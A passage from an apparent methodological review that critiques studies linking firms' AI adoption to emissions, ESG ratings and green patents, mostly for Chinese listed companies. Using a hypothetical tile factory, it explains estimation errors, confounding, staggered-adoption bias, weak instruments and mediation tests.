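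When a firm's emissions data were missing, Yang and colleagues estimated them from city totals instead of industry totals. They assigned each firm the same share of its city's emissions as it had of the city's industrial output. If output is close to revenue, the firm's emissions intensity is then the same as its city's, so two factories in the same city look equally clean.

Yang and colleagues' data also contain at least one very large outlier. They write that they limited the top and bottom 1% of all continuous variables, yet the highest carbon intensity is 29,275. Limiting the data this way would have given the top 1% of firm-years that same value, pushing the average above 290. The reported average is 159, so they can't have limited the carbon figures as described, and a few extreme firms may influence the estimates.

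Researchers can check a dataset for this method by dividing each firm's emissions by its operating cost. If the ratio is identical for all firms in an industry and year, the figures come from splitting an industry total by cost. Wu and Zhou's published results weakly suggest that their data were not produced this way. In their regression, a return on assets one percentage point higher is associated with an intensity about 1.5 kg higher, whereas the cost method would tend to make it lower. They measured profit a year earlier than emissions, which weakens the comparison.

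Changes in markups, the gap between prices and costs, can distort measures of firms' emission intensity even if the emissions figures are exactly right, as the last row of the table shows. Rodrigue, Sheng and Tan (2020), in *The Curious Case of the Missing Chinese Emissions*, studied sulphur dioxide from Chinese manufacturers around the time China joined the World Trade Organization. They found that standard methods exaggerate the fall in firms' emission intensity because they ignore changes in markups. Total emissions grew almost in step with manufacturing. Better technology held back their growth by 14% between 2000 and 2005, but shifts of resources between firms cancelled out the gain.

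One remedy is to correct revenue for price changes. He and Yang use constant-price euros, so an industry-wide price rise should not make European industries look cleaner in their study.

### Estimates from commercial databases

Companies that sell emissions data to investors face the same gaps. When a firm doesn't report its emissions, they often estimate them from its sales and industry. The simplest method multiplies the firm's revenue by its industry's average emissions per dollar of revenue, so the firm's recorded emissions intensity equals that average even if the firm cuts its emissions.

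The tile factory's revenue grew by 20% after it adopted AI. If it never reported its emissions, the database's estimate of them would also grow by 20%, although the factory's real emissions grew by only 8%. A study of total emissions would overstate the increase after adoption, and a study of emissions intensity would find no effect.

A different error appears when a firm starts to report its emissions. Suppose the database uses an estimate of 450 tonnes per million euros for tile makers, but one factory emits 400. Its owner uses a language model to prepare the firm's first emissions report, and the database replaces its estimate with the true figure. The firm's recorded intensity falls by 11% in the year it adopts AI, although nothing has changed at the kilns. A tile maker that emits more than the estimate would show a rise instead but, as with ESG ratings, has less reason to publish. Researchers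 can avoid this error by leaving out any year in which a firm's figure switches from estimated to reported.

Finance researchers disagree about how much these estimates matter. In *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) re-examined evidence that American companies with higher emissions earn higher share returns. They found that estimated emissions differ systematically from reported ones and closely follow companies' financial figures. When they used only reported emissions, the link with returns disappeared. Bolton and Kacperczyk, who had published the original finding, disputed the criticism. In *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, Shaojun Zhang (2025) argued that the link arises because emissions rise with sales and investors see the emissions data only after a long delay.

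The dispute is about share prices, but AI studies have the same weakness, since AI may also change a firm's sales. Using only reported emissions removes the problem but limits the sample to firms that chose or were required to report, and AI may affect that choice.

### Electricity that drops out of the accounts

Even accurate figures can leave out part of a firm's effect. Most of these studies count only Scope 1 and 2 emissions, so they miss emissions from electricity use that moves from the firm to a supplier.

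The tile maker might run its accounts and design software on its own servers, which use 250,000 kWh of the factory's electricity a year, and then replace them with rented cloud computing, partly to get access to AI. Even if the cloud company used as much electricity for the same work, a panel study would record a cut of 100 tonnes, or 2.5%, in the tile maker's emissions in the year of adoption. That is larger than the 2.0% effect Wu and Zhou found.

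A firm can lower its reported Scope 2 emissions by buying certificates, without changing anything in the factory. Wind and solar generators can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour they produce, separately from the electricity. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies follow, a firm reports Scope 2 in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure takes into account certificates and green power contracts. If the tile factory used 10 million kWh and bought certificates for half of it, its location-based emissions would stay at 4,000 tonnes and its market-based emissions would fall to 2,000.

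Buying certificates may help finance new wind and solar farms, but often the farm already exists and would have run anyway. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed stricter rules for the market-based figure. A certificate would count only if the power was generated in the same hour that the firm used electricity, and on a grid that could deliver it to the firm. A factory that runs electric kilns at night could no longer cover their electricity use with solar certificates from midday. The organisation planned to publish the final standard in 2027.

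Certificates matter for AI studies only if adopters buy more of them than other firms do. That seems possible, since large companies are more likely both to use AI and to have climate targets. Location-based figures avoid this problem, as do estimates that multiply a firm's electricity use by a grid average.

Certificates and cloud computing explain little of Wu and Zhou's result, because both affect Scope 2 emissions and about five-sixths of the estimated cut was in Scope 1. A study that found emission cuts mainly from purchased electricity would need to rule out both explanations.

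Some studies leave out purchased electricity. *Carbon risk and labor investment efficiency*, which also covers Chinese listed companies, adds up emissions from combustion and leaks, production processes, waste and changes in land use. A tile factory that replaced gas kilns with electric ones would appear to eliminate nearly all of its emissions under this formula, even if the power came from coal.

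Supply chains are a larger omission. Chinese listed companies' indirect emissions, which come from purchased electricity and the rest of their supply chains, were well over twice their direct emissions from 2010 to 2019, according to *Value chain carbon footprints of Chinese listed companies*. A tile maker that stops making its own glaze and buys it from a chemical company lowers its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but making the glaze still produces emissions at the chemical company.

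Adding Scope 3 means relying on estimates again, because a firm can't read its suppliers' meters. Companies often multiply what they spend on a product by its industry's average emissions per dollar. If the tile maker's AI supplier halved its prices, the recorded emissions from that service would also halve, even though the servers used the same amount of power. Only data from the suppliers would show a real improvement.

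### What companies have to disclose

New California rules will produce more reported figures, but mostly for Scopes 1 and 2. According to Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026), about 2,500 large companies that do business in the state had until November 2026 to report their own emissions (Scope 1) and those from the power they use (Scope 2). The companies include private firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not published carbon reports before.

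Hours before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that California could require these reports but not the supply-chain reports due in 2027. The state could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

The ruling matters for research on AI because a company that rents AI would have counted the AI's emissions in its supply-chain report. The cloud company still has to report the electricity its servers use, but only as part of a total. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres' emissions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that technology companies' reports have no separate line for AI. The tile maker's 10 tonnes would be included in the cloud company's total, but an outsider couldn't identify them.

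## Can the firm studies show cause?

Even perfect emissions data would not show whether AI caused a firm's emissions to fall. In the best panel studies, firms' ESG ratings or carbon intensity improve slightly around the time the firms adopt AI, but the changes are small enough that something else could explain them. Studies of China's AI pilot zones don't solve this problem, because the government chose cities that were already strong in AI.

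### What else changes when a firm adopts AI

A confounder is something that affects both AI adoption and the outcome. Firm fixed effects leave in any that change around the time of adoption:

| Change | Why it may go with AI adoption | How it distorts AI's apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and spare cash | the firm can afford AI and new kilns in the same year | better for intensity, but growth can make it look worse for total emissions |
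| Better management | a new manager cuts waste and also buys AI | better |
| Wider digitalisation | AI arrives together with new meters and energy software | better |
| Green subsidies | firms that are good at winning grants get money for both | better |
| Tighter pollution rules | firms buy AI to monitor emissions and also fit cleaner equipment | better |
| China's 2020 carbon targets | large firms face more pressure to cut emissions and adopt more AI | better |
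| New disclosure rules | large listed firms must report more and adopt more AI | better for ratings, but worse for emissions if firms start counting more sources |

For ratings and emission intensity, nearly all of these make AI look more helpful than it is. Wu and Zhou estimate that AI cuts intensity by 2.0%, an effect small enough for even a modest bias to produce. They would get the same figure if AI had no effect and one adopter in ten also replaced old equipment, cutting its intensity by 20%, while other firms made no such change.

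Wu and Zhou tested whether wider digitalisation explained their result by searching annual reports for "digital technology", "digital network" and "data mining". Controlling for these terms reduced their estimate only from 9.4 to 9.1 kg per 10,000 yuan of revenue. This is some evidence against digitalisation as the main explanation, but searching for three phrases is a crude way to detect changes such as new meters in a factory. Their regression also includes a measure of environmental regulation. However, it has no separate year effects for each industry, so a new rule for cement makers, for example, could still affect the result.

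In September 2020 China pledged that its CO2 emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would become carbon neutral before 2060. Year fixed effects remove the average response to the pledge, but not any extra response by firms that adopted AI. When Li and colleagues dropped 2020–2023 from their sample, their estimate of AI's benefit grew, which suggests that the pledge isn't the main explanation for it.

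A firm's environmental performance can also affect whether it adopts AI. Suppose worn insulation raises the tile factory's emissions from 4,000 to 4,400 tonnes in one year. The local regulator complains, so the owner repairs the kilns and buys an AI system to monitor them. Emissions return to 4,000 tonnes. If we compared the factory with others whose emissions stayed the same, AI would appear to have cut emissions by 400 tonnes, although the repair caused the entire drop.

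Wu and Zhou acknowledge that pressure to cut carbon may lead firms to adopt AI. This usually makes AI's effect look better than it is, because firms under pressure also take other measures to cut carbon. It could make the effect look worse than it is if firms adopt AI while their emissions are rising and the rise continues.

### When firms adopt at different times

Ordinary difference-in-differences can give a wrong answer, even without confounders, when firms adopt AI at different times and its effect changes as they gain experience.

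Take two equally large groups of tile makers whose emission intensity would stay at 100 without AI. AI lowers it by 2 in the first year of use and by 8 in the second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, adopts in year 2 | 100 | 98 | 92 |
| Late group, adopts in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early group's intensity falls by 2 and the late group's doesn't change, so the comparison correctly gives a cut of 2. Between years 2 and 3, the late group's intensity falls by 2, but the early group's falls by another 6 as its firms learn to use AI better. Compared with the early group, the late group seems to have done worse by 4.

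In this example, a regression with firm and year fixed effects averages the two comparisons (−2 and +4), so it estimates that AI raises emission intensity by 1. AI actually lowered it in every case, by 4 on average.

The error shrinks if many firms never adopt. If such firms make up half the sample and their intensity stays at 100, the same regression gives a cut of 2.6, which has the right sign but is still a third too small.

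The error can also exaggerate the benefit. If AI lowers intensity by 8 in the first year and only 2 in the second, the true average is a cut of 6, but the regression gives 7.4 when half the firms never adopt. This case may be closer to Wu and Zhou's data, because their full-sample effect was significant only in the year of adoption and the year after.

Newer methods, like the one in the wastewater study, leave earlier adopters out of the comparison group. Wu and Zhou used one developed by Callaway and Sant'Anna and still found a significant fall in intensity. They graph the result without giving an average, so it is hard to tell whether the 2.0% estimate is too high or too low. Ren and colleagues' corrected estimates of the gain in ESG scores were larger than their main estimate, as expected if the effect grows over time. Cui, in *How AI Application Empowers Corporate Green Transformation*,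 used two further methods to study green patents in AI pilot zones.

These methods fix only the choice of comparison group. If adopters repair their kilns in the year they buy AI, a corrected estimate will still include the effect of the repairs.

### What trends before adoption can show

Researchers often check their comparison with a parallel-trends plot. For each year before and after adoption, the plot shows how much the gap in environmental performance between adopters and other firms differs from the gap in a base year, usually the year before adoption. If the points for the years before adoption are close to zero, the two groups were following similar trends before the adopters started using AI.

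Such a plot can reveal an obvious problem, like emissions that were already falling faster at firms that later adopted AI. But researchers usually accept the assumption if none of the points before adoption is statistically significant, and this check can miss a trend large enough to distort the results.

If adopters' intensity was already falling by 3 kg a year relative to other firms', and AI had no effect, the plot would show +6 kg three years before adoption and +3 kg two years before. Neither point would be clearly different from zero, because Wu and Zhou's main estimate has a margin of error of nearly 10 kg and estimates for single years are probably less certain. If the trend continued, the points for the adoption year and the two years after it would be −3, −6 and −9 kg. Their average is almost two-thirds of the 9.4 kg reduction that Wu and Zhou attribute to AI.

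For example, *Artificial Intelligence Technology Applications and Energy Utilization Efficiency* (2025), a study of Chinese cities, reports a "slight upward trend" in energy efficiency in the pilot zones before they began. None of the yearly estimates was significant, and the researchers concluded that the assumption held.

A plot also can't separate the effect of AI from that of another change that begins at the same time. If the tile maker installed new kilns and AI in January 2021, the line would be flat before that date and fall afterwards, whether the kilns or the AI saved the energy.

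Wu and Zhou's plot shows no significant differences before adoption, but another of their tests is less reassuring. When they moved every adoption date one year earlier, the estimated cut shrank from 9.4 to 0.6 kg. A real effect should have kept most of its size, because the test still counted every year of AI use as adoption. Intensity may have been unusually high in the year before adoption, as at the factory with worn insulation. The plot doesn't clearly show this, so chance is another possible explanation.

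Wu and Zhou also ran a placebo test, in which they repeatedly labelled randomly chosen firms as AI adopters. The estimates averaged +2.9 kg, but they should average about zero if the test has no built-in difference between the groups. Wu and Zhou used the real adopters as the comparison group, so the randomly labelled firms may have looked worse only because the real adopters had improved. In that case the test repeats the original comparison in reverse and provides little new evidence.

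### Instruments that share the problem

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes how likely a firm is to adopt AI and affects its environmental performance only through adoption. If researchers find one, they can estimate AI's effect from the part of adoption that the instrument explains, and ignore the part that depends on a firm's cash or management.

Wu and Zhou's instrument is the share of other firms in the same industry that use AI. The idea is that a tile maker is more likely to adopt AI if its rivals have, but its rivals' software doesn't affect emissions from its own kilns.

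An industry-wide regulation breaks this reasoning. Imagine 100 tile makers and 100 furniture makers, and suppose that AI has no effect on emissions. A new rule makes all tile makers fit better insulation, which cuts their intensity by 8%. It also makes them monitor their kilns, so many buy AI:

| | AI users before | AI users after | Change in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile makers | 10% | 50% | −8% |
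| Furniture makers | 10% | 20% | 0% |

AI use rises by 30 percentage points more among tile makers, and their intensity falls by 8% more. The instrumental-variable estimate is the difference in intensity divided by the difference in AI use, or −8% ÷ 0.30 ≈ −27%. This implies that AI cuts a firm's intensity by more than a quarter, even though AI had no effect on it.

An ordinary comparison would also be wrong, but by much less. The 50 new adopters, 40 of them tile makers, cut their intensity by 6.4% on average, and the other 150 firms cut theirs by 3.2%, so AI appears to add 3.2 percentage points to the cut. The instrument makes the error eight times larger because it uses only the differences between industries, and the regulation affects those differences.

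Separate year effects for each industry would remove the regulation's influence, but also nearly all the variation in the instrument, which is almost identical for every firm in an industry and year. Wu and Zhou's second instrument, adoption by other firms in the same industry and region, would keep some variation, but a regional rule for that industry would make it invalid for the same reason.

This problem, as well as measurement error, may explain why Shen and colleagues' estimate for ESG ratings grew 38-fold when they used the same kind of instrument.

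Wu and Zhou's estimate changed little, from −9.404 kg to −9.402 kg with the industry instrument and −11.000 kg with the regional one. They take this as a sign that confounding and reverse causation are not serious. But the agreement is weak evidence if an industry-wide change affects both estimates. The match between the first two estimates is also surprisingly close, because the two methods use different parts of the data and the original estimate has a standard error of almost 5 kg. Readers can't easily check it because the two table columns the article cites contain the results for growing and mature firms.

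Instruments based on geography or public policy have similar weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence Technology Applications and Energy Utilization Efficiency* uses the ruggedness of a city's land, multiplied by time, as its instrument. Rugged land makes it harder to build the networks that AI needs, though this obstacle shrinks as technology improves. But rugged land also makes roads and railways harder to build and influences which industries settle in a city. If new railways reach hilly cities later, those cities' energy efficiency could change for reasons unrelated to AI. An instrument based on how many telephones a city had decades ago would have the same problem, because well-connected cities also attracted different industries.

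The study shows a strong link between rugged land and AI, with a first-stage F-statistic of 105, where researchers usually want at least 10. The F-statistic doesn't measure whether the land affects energy use in other ways. As further support, the study plots the instrument, ruggedness, against the part of energy efficiency that the regression leaves unexplained, and finds no pattern. If that unexplained part comes from the instrumental-variable regression, it could not be correlated overall with ruggedness, because with a single instrument the method removes any such correlation by construction.

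*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) uses the number of AI policies in force in a firm's province as its instrument, based on 1,343 Chinese policies from 2016 to 2022. The study is about productivity, and the same instrument would be a poor choice for studying emissions, because the policies include subsidies and tax cuts that give firms money they could spend on new kilns, and a province that promotes AI may also promote clean technology.

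### China's AI pilot zones

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that affects some firms and not others, ideally for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Several researchers, including Xie and colleagues, treat China's AI pilot zones as a natural experiment, comparing listed firms in the zones with firms elsewhere.

China has two programmes with similar names. The industry ministry runs "innovation and application" zones. It approved Shanghai's Pudong district, Shenzhen, Jinan and Qingdao in 2019, Beijing, Tianjin's Binhai district, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu in 2021, and Nanjing, Wuhan and Changsha in 2022. The science ministry runs "innovation and development" zones and planned about 20 by 2023.

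The overlap can spoil the comparison. Beijing joined the science ministry's programme in February 2019, according to *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance*, two years before it joined the industry ministry's. A study of the industry ministry's zones therefore counts Beijing's firms as unaffected in 2019 and 2020, although they were already in a national AI zone.

Zhai and Huang (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence affect the environmental performance of enterprises?*, say they study the science ministry's programme but list the industry ministry's cities and dates. They report that zones cover 18.1% of their firm-years. In Cui's study the share is only 11.8% over the same period, even though Cui's list includes the three cities added in 2022 and Zhai and Huang's does not. It is therefore unclear which cities and dates Zhai and Huang used.

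The main firm-level results are:

| Study | Outcome | Firm-years | Estimated gain | Share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Huazheng ESG score | 18,667 | 0.569 points | 10% |
| Zhai and Huang | Huazheng environmental score | 38,677 | 1.271 points | 17% |
| Cui | green patent applications (logarithm) | 37,578 | 0.060 | 10% |

None of these outcomes is a physical measure of pollution. Researchers have also studied whole cities. Using data from 2003 to 2021, Wan and Li find in *How do AI pilot policies affect urban carbon emissions?* that carbon emissions fell in cities with an AI pilot policy. *Artificial Intelligence Technology Applications and Energy Utilization Efficiency* finds that the industry ministry's zones raised energy efficiency but had no significant effect on neighbouring cities. However, the paper estimates energy use from electricity, natural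 gas and liquefied petroleum gas. This leaves out coal burned directly in factories, so a city could appear to use less energy if its factories switched from gas to coal.

The government did not choose cities for its AI pilot zones at random. Under the PRC Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), cities apply, and the zones go to places that already have strong AI resources, such as top universities, national laboratories and leading technology companies. The PRC Ministry of Science and Technology (2020) kept this approach in its revised rules.

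The same probably holds for the industry ministry's zones. *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* suggests that the government considered a city's research base, AI industry, infrastructure, foreign trade, policy support and economic development when choosing them. Firm fixed effects remove the cities' initial lead but not any tendency to improve faster. Shenzhen's firms might have pulled further ahead of firms in poorer cities after 2019 even without a zone.

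Xie and colleagues tried to account for this with the city controls that raised their estimate to 5.5 points. They multiplied each city characteristic by an indicator for the years after the city became a zone, which may explain the jump. If the indicator is always zero for cities outside the zones, as their description suggests, the controls only let the zone's effect vary with the city's characteristics and don't adjust for differences between strong and weak cities. The 5.5 points would then be the predicted effect in a zone with no AI patents, AI companies or economic output, and no such city exists.

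Checks that account for other policies are more useful. Xie and colleagues' result remains significant after they control for green-finance and low-carbon city programmes that began new rounds in 2017. When Zhai and Huang exclude places with carbon trading, new-energy or smart-city programmes, their estimate falls only from 1.271 to 1.153 points. These policies therefore probably explain little of the gain, but the cities with zones may have changed in other ways.

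The samples include thousands of firms, but only 12 cities became application zones by 2022. A clean-air campaign by Shenzhen's government, for example, would affect all the listed firms there at once. A thousand firms in 12 cities therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand firms that each adopted AI for their own reasons.

Cui's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they allow for related errors within firms and industries but not within cities. Cui's placebo test has the same weakness, because it assigns imaginary zones to individual firms scattered across the country. It therefore can't show how often a local event in a few cities would produce a similar result.

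The corrected estimates are also weaker than they appear. Cui finds an effect with both methods, but not until three years after a zone begins. Since the data end in 2022, the result comes from that single year in the places that became zones in 2019.

Some of Cui's figures are inconsistent. The paper lists 12 zone cities, but describes 221 other cities as 77.8% of the total, which implies about 63 zone cities. The discussion of the placebo test gives the main estimate as 0.0133 instead of 0.0598. The text calls the effect in capital-intensive industries positive, but the table shows a significant fall in green patents. This last error matters for the environmental conclusion because these industries run the large furnaces and motors where AI might save the most energy.

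**A policy's effect differs from AI's effect.** Many firms in a zone don't use AI, and many firms elsewhere do. Cui also finds that the zones increased firms' outside financing, research subsidies, share of staff in research and quality of disclosure. Any of these could increase green patents without AI.

Zhai and Huang's result, like Xie and colleagues', looks too large to come from AI adoption alone. Even if a zone persuaded every firm to adopt AI, the 1.271-point gain Zhai and Huang found would be almost four times the environmental gain Ren and colleagues found among adopters. If the zone raised AI use by only 20 percentage points, adoption would have to raise a firm's score by 6.4 points (1.271 ÷ 0.20) to produce that gain.

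It is likely that either the zones changed other things besides AI use or the cities would have improved without them. Either way, these studies are better evidence of whether the government's AI programme helped firms than of whether using AI did.

### One group of firms and many possible tests

At least five of the zone studies, including the three in the table, use largely the same companies and a similar set of cities. *人工智能政策何以赋能企业可持续发展绩效?* ("How can AI policy improve firms' sustainable development performance?") covers Chinese listed companies from 2013 to 2024. 张 and 徐, in *人工智能试点区如何推动企业实现低碳转型* ("How AI pilot zones drive firms' low-carbon transition"), cover non-financial ones from 2015 to 2024. Both papers find benefits. But if Shenzhen's listed firms improved after 2019 for an unrelated reason, all five studies could find that AI zones work.

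张 and 徐 also find that the benefit is weaker at firms with better environmental disclosure. One possible reason is that these firms had less to gain from improving their reports, as with ESG ratings. This would be worth testing with metered energy use.

Researchers can also reasonably analyse these data in many ways. They can measure AI with keywords, patents or zones, choose among several ratings or carbon figures, start the sample in a different year and change the controls. If AI has no effect and a researcher tries 20 independent versions, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Real versions overlap, which lowers this figure, but a researcher can try more than 20.

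Published robustness checks don't necessarily solve this problem, because they often make only small changes to the analysis. Wu and Zhou report six alternative versions of their full-sample estimate. One only reclassifies firms by stage of life, which can't affect a regression that includes all of them, so it repeats the main result exactly. Four others drop a few regions or industries or add a control, and the estimate stays between 9.1 and 9.6 kg.

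Publication bias arises when journals or researchers favour significant results, and it makes effects look larger and more common than they are. Wu and Zhou's standard error is about 1.04% of average intensity, so an estimated cut must exceed 1.7% to be significant at the 10% level. Suppose AI's true effect is a cut of 1%, many researchers run equally precise studies, and only significant cuts are published. About a quarter of the studies would be published, and their average estimate would be a cut of 2.3%, more than double the true effect.

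One sign of publication bias is a cluster of results that only just pass a significance test. An estimate divided by its standard error must be at least 1.64 to be significant at the 10% level and 1.96 at the 5% level. This ratio is 1.9 for Wu and Zhou, 2.1 for Ren and colleagues and 2.2 for Shen and colleagues. Three results from overlapping samples are too few to demonstrate bias, but they look like what it would produce.

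A funnel plot, another common test, compares the results of large and small studies. Without publication bias, small studies should overestimate the true effect about as often as they underestimate it, so a shortage of small studies with unfavourable results may be a sign of this bias. The test needs many independent estimates of the same effect. The Chinese panels share companies and measure outcomes as different as patents and kilograms of CO2, so a funnel plot of them would be hard to interpret.

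### What the best panels still establish

The panel studies with firm and year fixed effects rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that AI adopters were cleaner firms all along. The adopters' published ratings and carbon figures did change around the time they adopted AI, but the studies can't show how much of that change came from AI rather than new equipment, regulation or better reporting.

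The firm studies do make a large average effect on emission intensity unlikely. Wu and Zhou estimate a 2.0% cut. If AI typically cut emission intensity by 10%, other changes would have to hide most of the benefit, but nearly all the likely confounders would exaggerate it. Errors in identifying adopters could hide some of it. In the earlier example, a 10% error rate halved the estimate, so a true cut of 4% could appear as 2%. Confounders or chance could equally account for the whole 2%.

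The evidence in these samples therefore fits a true effect between zero and a cut of about 4% for the older kinds of AI. The French wastewater plants, which installed AI in a nearly random order, used 3.0% less electricity afterward. This is in the same range, although it covers one process rather than a whole company.

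## Tests of the proposed mechanisms: green innovation, resource allocation and governance

At Veolia's wastewater plants, researchers could use meter readings to see how AI saved electricity. Panel studies of whole companies lack such readings, so researchers look for a mediator, a variable through which AI may affect environmental performance, such as green patents or workforce skills. Most of these studies show that AI users have more of the mediator, but not that the mediator lowers emissions.

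### How the panels test a mechanism

A full test uses three regressions, shown here without their control variables:

Outcome = c × AI

Mediator = a × AI

Outcome = c′ × AI + b × Mediator

AI's total effect is c. The part that runs through the mediator is a × b, and c′ is the rest.

*Does AI Application Enhance Corporate ESG Performance?* (2025) tests whether AI replaces routine jobs and leads firms to employ a larger share of graduates, who then improve ESG performance. It uses data on 3,646 Chinese listed companies from 2011 to 2022. The estimated effect of AI on the graduate share (a) is 0.0237, and the estimated effect of the graduate share on the ESG rating (b) is 0.0038. Their product, 0.00009, is about 0.7% of AI's total effect on the rating, which is 0.0138. The researchers conclude that AI works by changing the workforce because a and b are both statistically significant (b only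 at the 10% level), but significance does not show that this mechanism explains much of the total effect.

Other researchers skip the third regression. Li and colleagues estimate only AI's effect on the mediator and argue from theory that the mediator affects the outcome. *The Impact of AI on Corporate Green Transformation* (2025), which covers 4,103 Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2022, does the same. Skipping the third regression avoids getting a wrong value for b when something else affects both the mediator and the outcome, but it leaves the mediator's effect on the outcome untested.

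Jing and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on ESG Performance of Manufacturing Firms*, do run the third regression of the mediation test, but without firm fixed effects. In their main regression on 1,068 Chinese manufacturers, adding these effects raises the explained share of the variation in ESG ratings from 6% to 61%. Lasting differences between firms therefore explain much of the variation, and the mediation test doesn't control for them.

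| Study | Proposed mediators | Outcome | Test of the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ESG rating, green patents | yearly emission cuts relative to revenue | none |
| *The Impact of AI on Corporate Green Transformation* | research spending, green patents | green productivity | none |
| Jing and Zhang | green patents | ESG rating | yes, without firm fixed effects |
| *Does AI Application Enhance Corporate ESG Performance?* | share of graduates | ESG rating | yes, but the channel carries under 1% |
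| *Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Energy Management, and Corporate Energy Transition* | green innovation, operating efficiency, resource allocation | energy use, energy intensity, carbon intensity | yes, but "AI" is machinery per employee |

Even a complete test can give a false result if an unmeasured factor, such as the quality of management, drives everything:

- **Proposed mechanism:** AI → green patents → lower emissions
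- **Alternative:** better management → AI, better management → green patents, and better management → lower emissions

Suppose 100 of 200 tile makers each appoint a better manager. Each new manager files two green patents and separately cuts the firm's emissions by 10% with new insulation. Of these 100 firms, 60 also adopt AI. The other 100 file no green patents and cut no emissions, but 20 of them adopt AI. Neither AI nor the patents affect emissions.

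| | Firms | Green patents per firm | Average cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adopters | 80 | 1.50 | 7.5% |
| Other firms | 120 | 0.67 | 3.3% |

A researcher would find that adopters file more green patents than non-adopters and cut emissions by 4.2 percentage points more. In the third regression, each patent would be associated with a cut of exactly 5 percentage points, and AI's remaining effect would be zero. The researcher would naturally conclude that AI cuts emissions entirely through green patents, even though the managers' insulation caused every cut. Firm fixed effects wouldn't correct this error, because the managers are new.

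### Green innovation

Companies that use more AI file more green patents. *The Impact of AI on Corporate Green Transformation* finds that a doubling of AI terms in a firm's annual report is associated with about 5% more green invention patents filed independently the next year, and 1% more filed jointly with partners. Li and colleagues count AI patents instead of words, and find that a doubling is associated with about 15% more green patents. These percentages are approximate because the researchers add one to the counts before taking logarithms. Houde and Wang also find more green innovation after Chinese firms adopt AI.

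Part of Li and colleagues' result may come from counting the same patents as both AI and green. A typical firm in their sample files five or six green patents a year, so their estimate implies that a firm with one AI patent files roughly one more green patent than a firm with none. Their AI search terms include "smart environmental protection", so the extra green patent could be the AI patent itself.

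Firms that use AI may also patent more of everything. If a tile maker's yearly patents rise from 20 to 40 and its green patents from 2 to 4, its green patents have doubled but are still 10% of the total, so its research is no greener. Neither Li and colleagues nor Jing and Zhang control for a firm's total number of patents. A better test would use the green share of patents, or check whether other patents rise by the same proportion.

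The figures for research spending support the same conclusion. In *The Impact of AI on Corporate Green Transformation*, a doubling of AI terms is associated with 5% more green patents and 78% more research and development (R&D) spending. The increase in R&D spending is far too large to be a believable effect of AI, especially since the study controls for R&D intensity. Firms that were expanding their research anyway probably also wrote more about AI. More research also does not necessarily help the environment, since Feng and colleagues list higher R&D spending among the ways AI raises emissions.

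Green patent counts do not show whether anyone uses the patented technology. Jing and Zhang distinguish green invention patents, which cover new technical solutions, from green utility models, which generally cover improvements to existing technology. Utility models should be closer to use in production, but both counts come from applications, and a firm can apply for a patent without building the device. Cao and colleagues found that environmental technology helped mainly when it served a company's core business, which is another reason not to treat all green patents alike.

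The timing also fits badly with green patents causing the fall in carbon intensity, since the patents should have come first. Wu and Zhou found a significant fall only in the year of AI adoption and the year after, which is very soon for a firm to invent a cleaner process with AI, file a patent and install the equipment. In Cui's corrected estimates, green patents didn't rise until three years after an AI pilot zone began. The comparison is loose because the two studies measure AI differently.

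Li and colleagues' own data could provide a better test. For green patents to explain all of AI's estimated effect, doubling a firm's green patents would have to improve its emission-cut score by about 0.10, or 13% of the average. That is plausible enough to be worth checking, ideally with patents from several years earlier.

### Productivity, inventory and skills

Houde and Wang find that AI adoption is associated with higher overall productivity, better inventory efficiency, more energy management and a larger share of specialised labour. Energy management is the most informative of these because it is closest to the direct control that saved electricity at the wastewater plants. The other three could improve without any change in energy use.

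Better inventory management can produce a temporary fall in emissions that looks permanent. Suppose the tile factory normally keeps 100,000 unsold boxes, and AI forecasts let it manage with 50,000. In the year of the change, it can make 50,000 fewer boxes than it sells, which avoids 200 tonnes of CO2 at 4 kg per box. The next year, production has to match sales again and the reduction ends, unless smaller stocks also mean fewer broken or unsellable tiles. This pattern would resemble Wu and Zhou's result, although their data can't show whether inventory caused it.

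*The Impact of AI on Corporate Green Transformation* uses green total factor productivity, which compares a firm's output with its pollution and its inputs, including energy. Firms that use AI improve on this measure, but a firm's score can rise even when its total energy use rises, if output grows faster. The effect is weaker in high-pollution industries, where an improvement would matter most. The researchers suggest this is because changing production there costs more and is riskier.

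Only *Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Energy Management, and Corporate Energy Transition* sets out to test mediators against total energy use as well as intensity. It reports that green innovation, operating efficiency and resource allocation all help to explain the savings. It also argues that AI curbs investment in low-return expansion. This is the version of the resource-allocation argument most favourable to the environment, because forgone expansion uses no energy. But AI could just as well identify profitable expansion, which would use energy.

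Their measure of AI especially weakens the test of resource allocation, which means how a firm combines capital and labour. A firm that raises its machinery per employee also changes that combination, so the supposed cause and the mediator are largely the same change.

The evidence on workforce skills has a similar difficulty, because a firm's share of graduates can rise without it hiring any. If a tile maker with 28 graduates among 100 employees dismisses ten packers without degrees, its graduate share rises from 28% to 31%. *Does AI Application Enhance Corporate ESG Performance?* partly answers this by showing that the number of graduates also rises with AI use. But for firms on China's two stock market boards for younger technology and growth companies, the same calculation attributes only about 0.1% of AI's effect to graduates.

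The researchers also tested whether AI's benefit is larger at firms with more graduates, and found that it isn't. They take this to mean that AI can't improve ESG performance by changing the workforce, which contradicts their main conclusion. But the test doesn't measure whether AI changes the workforce. AI could lead firms to hire more graduates without those graduates making AI work better, and graduates could make AI work better even if AI didn't lead firms to hire them.

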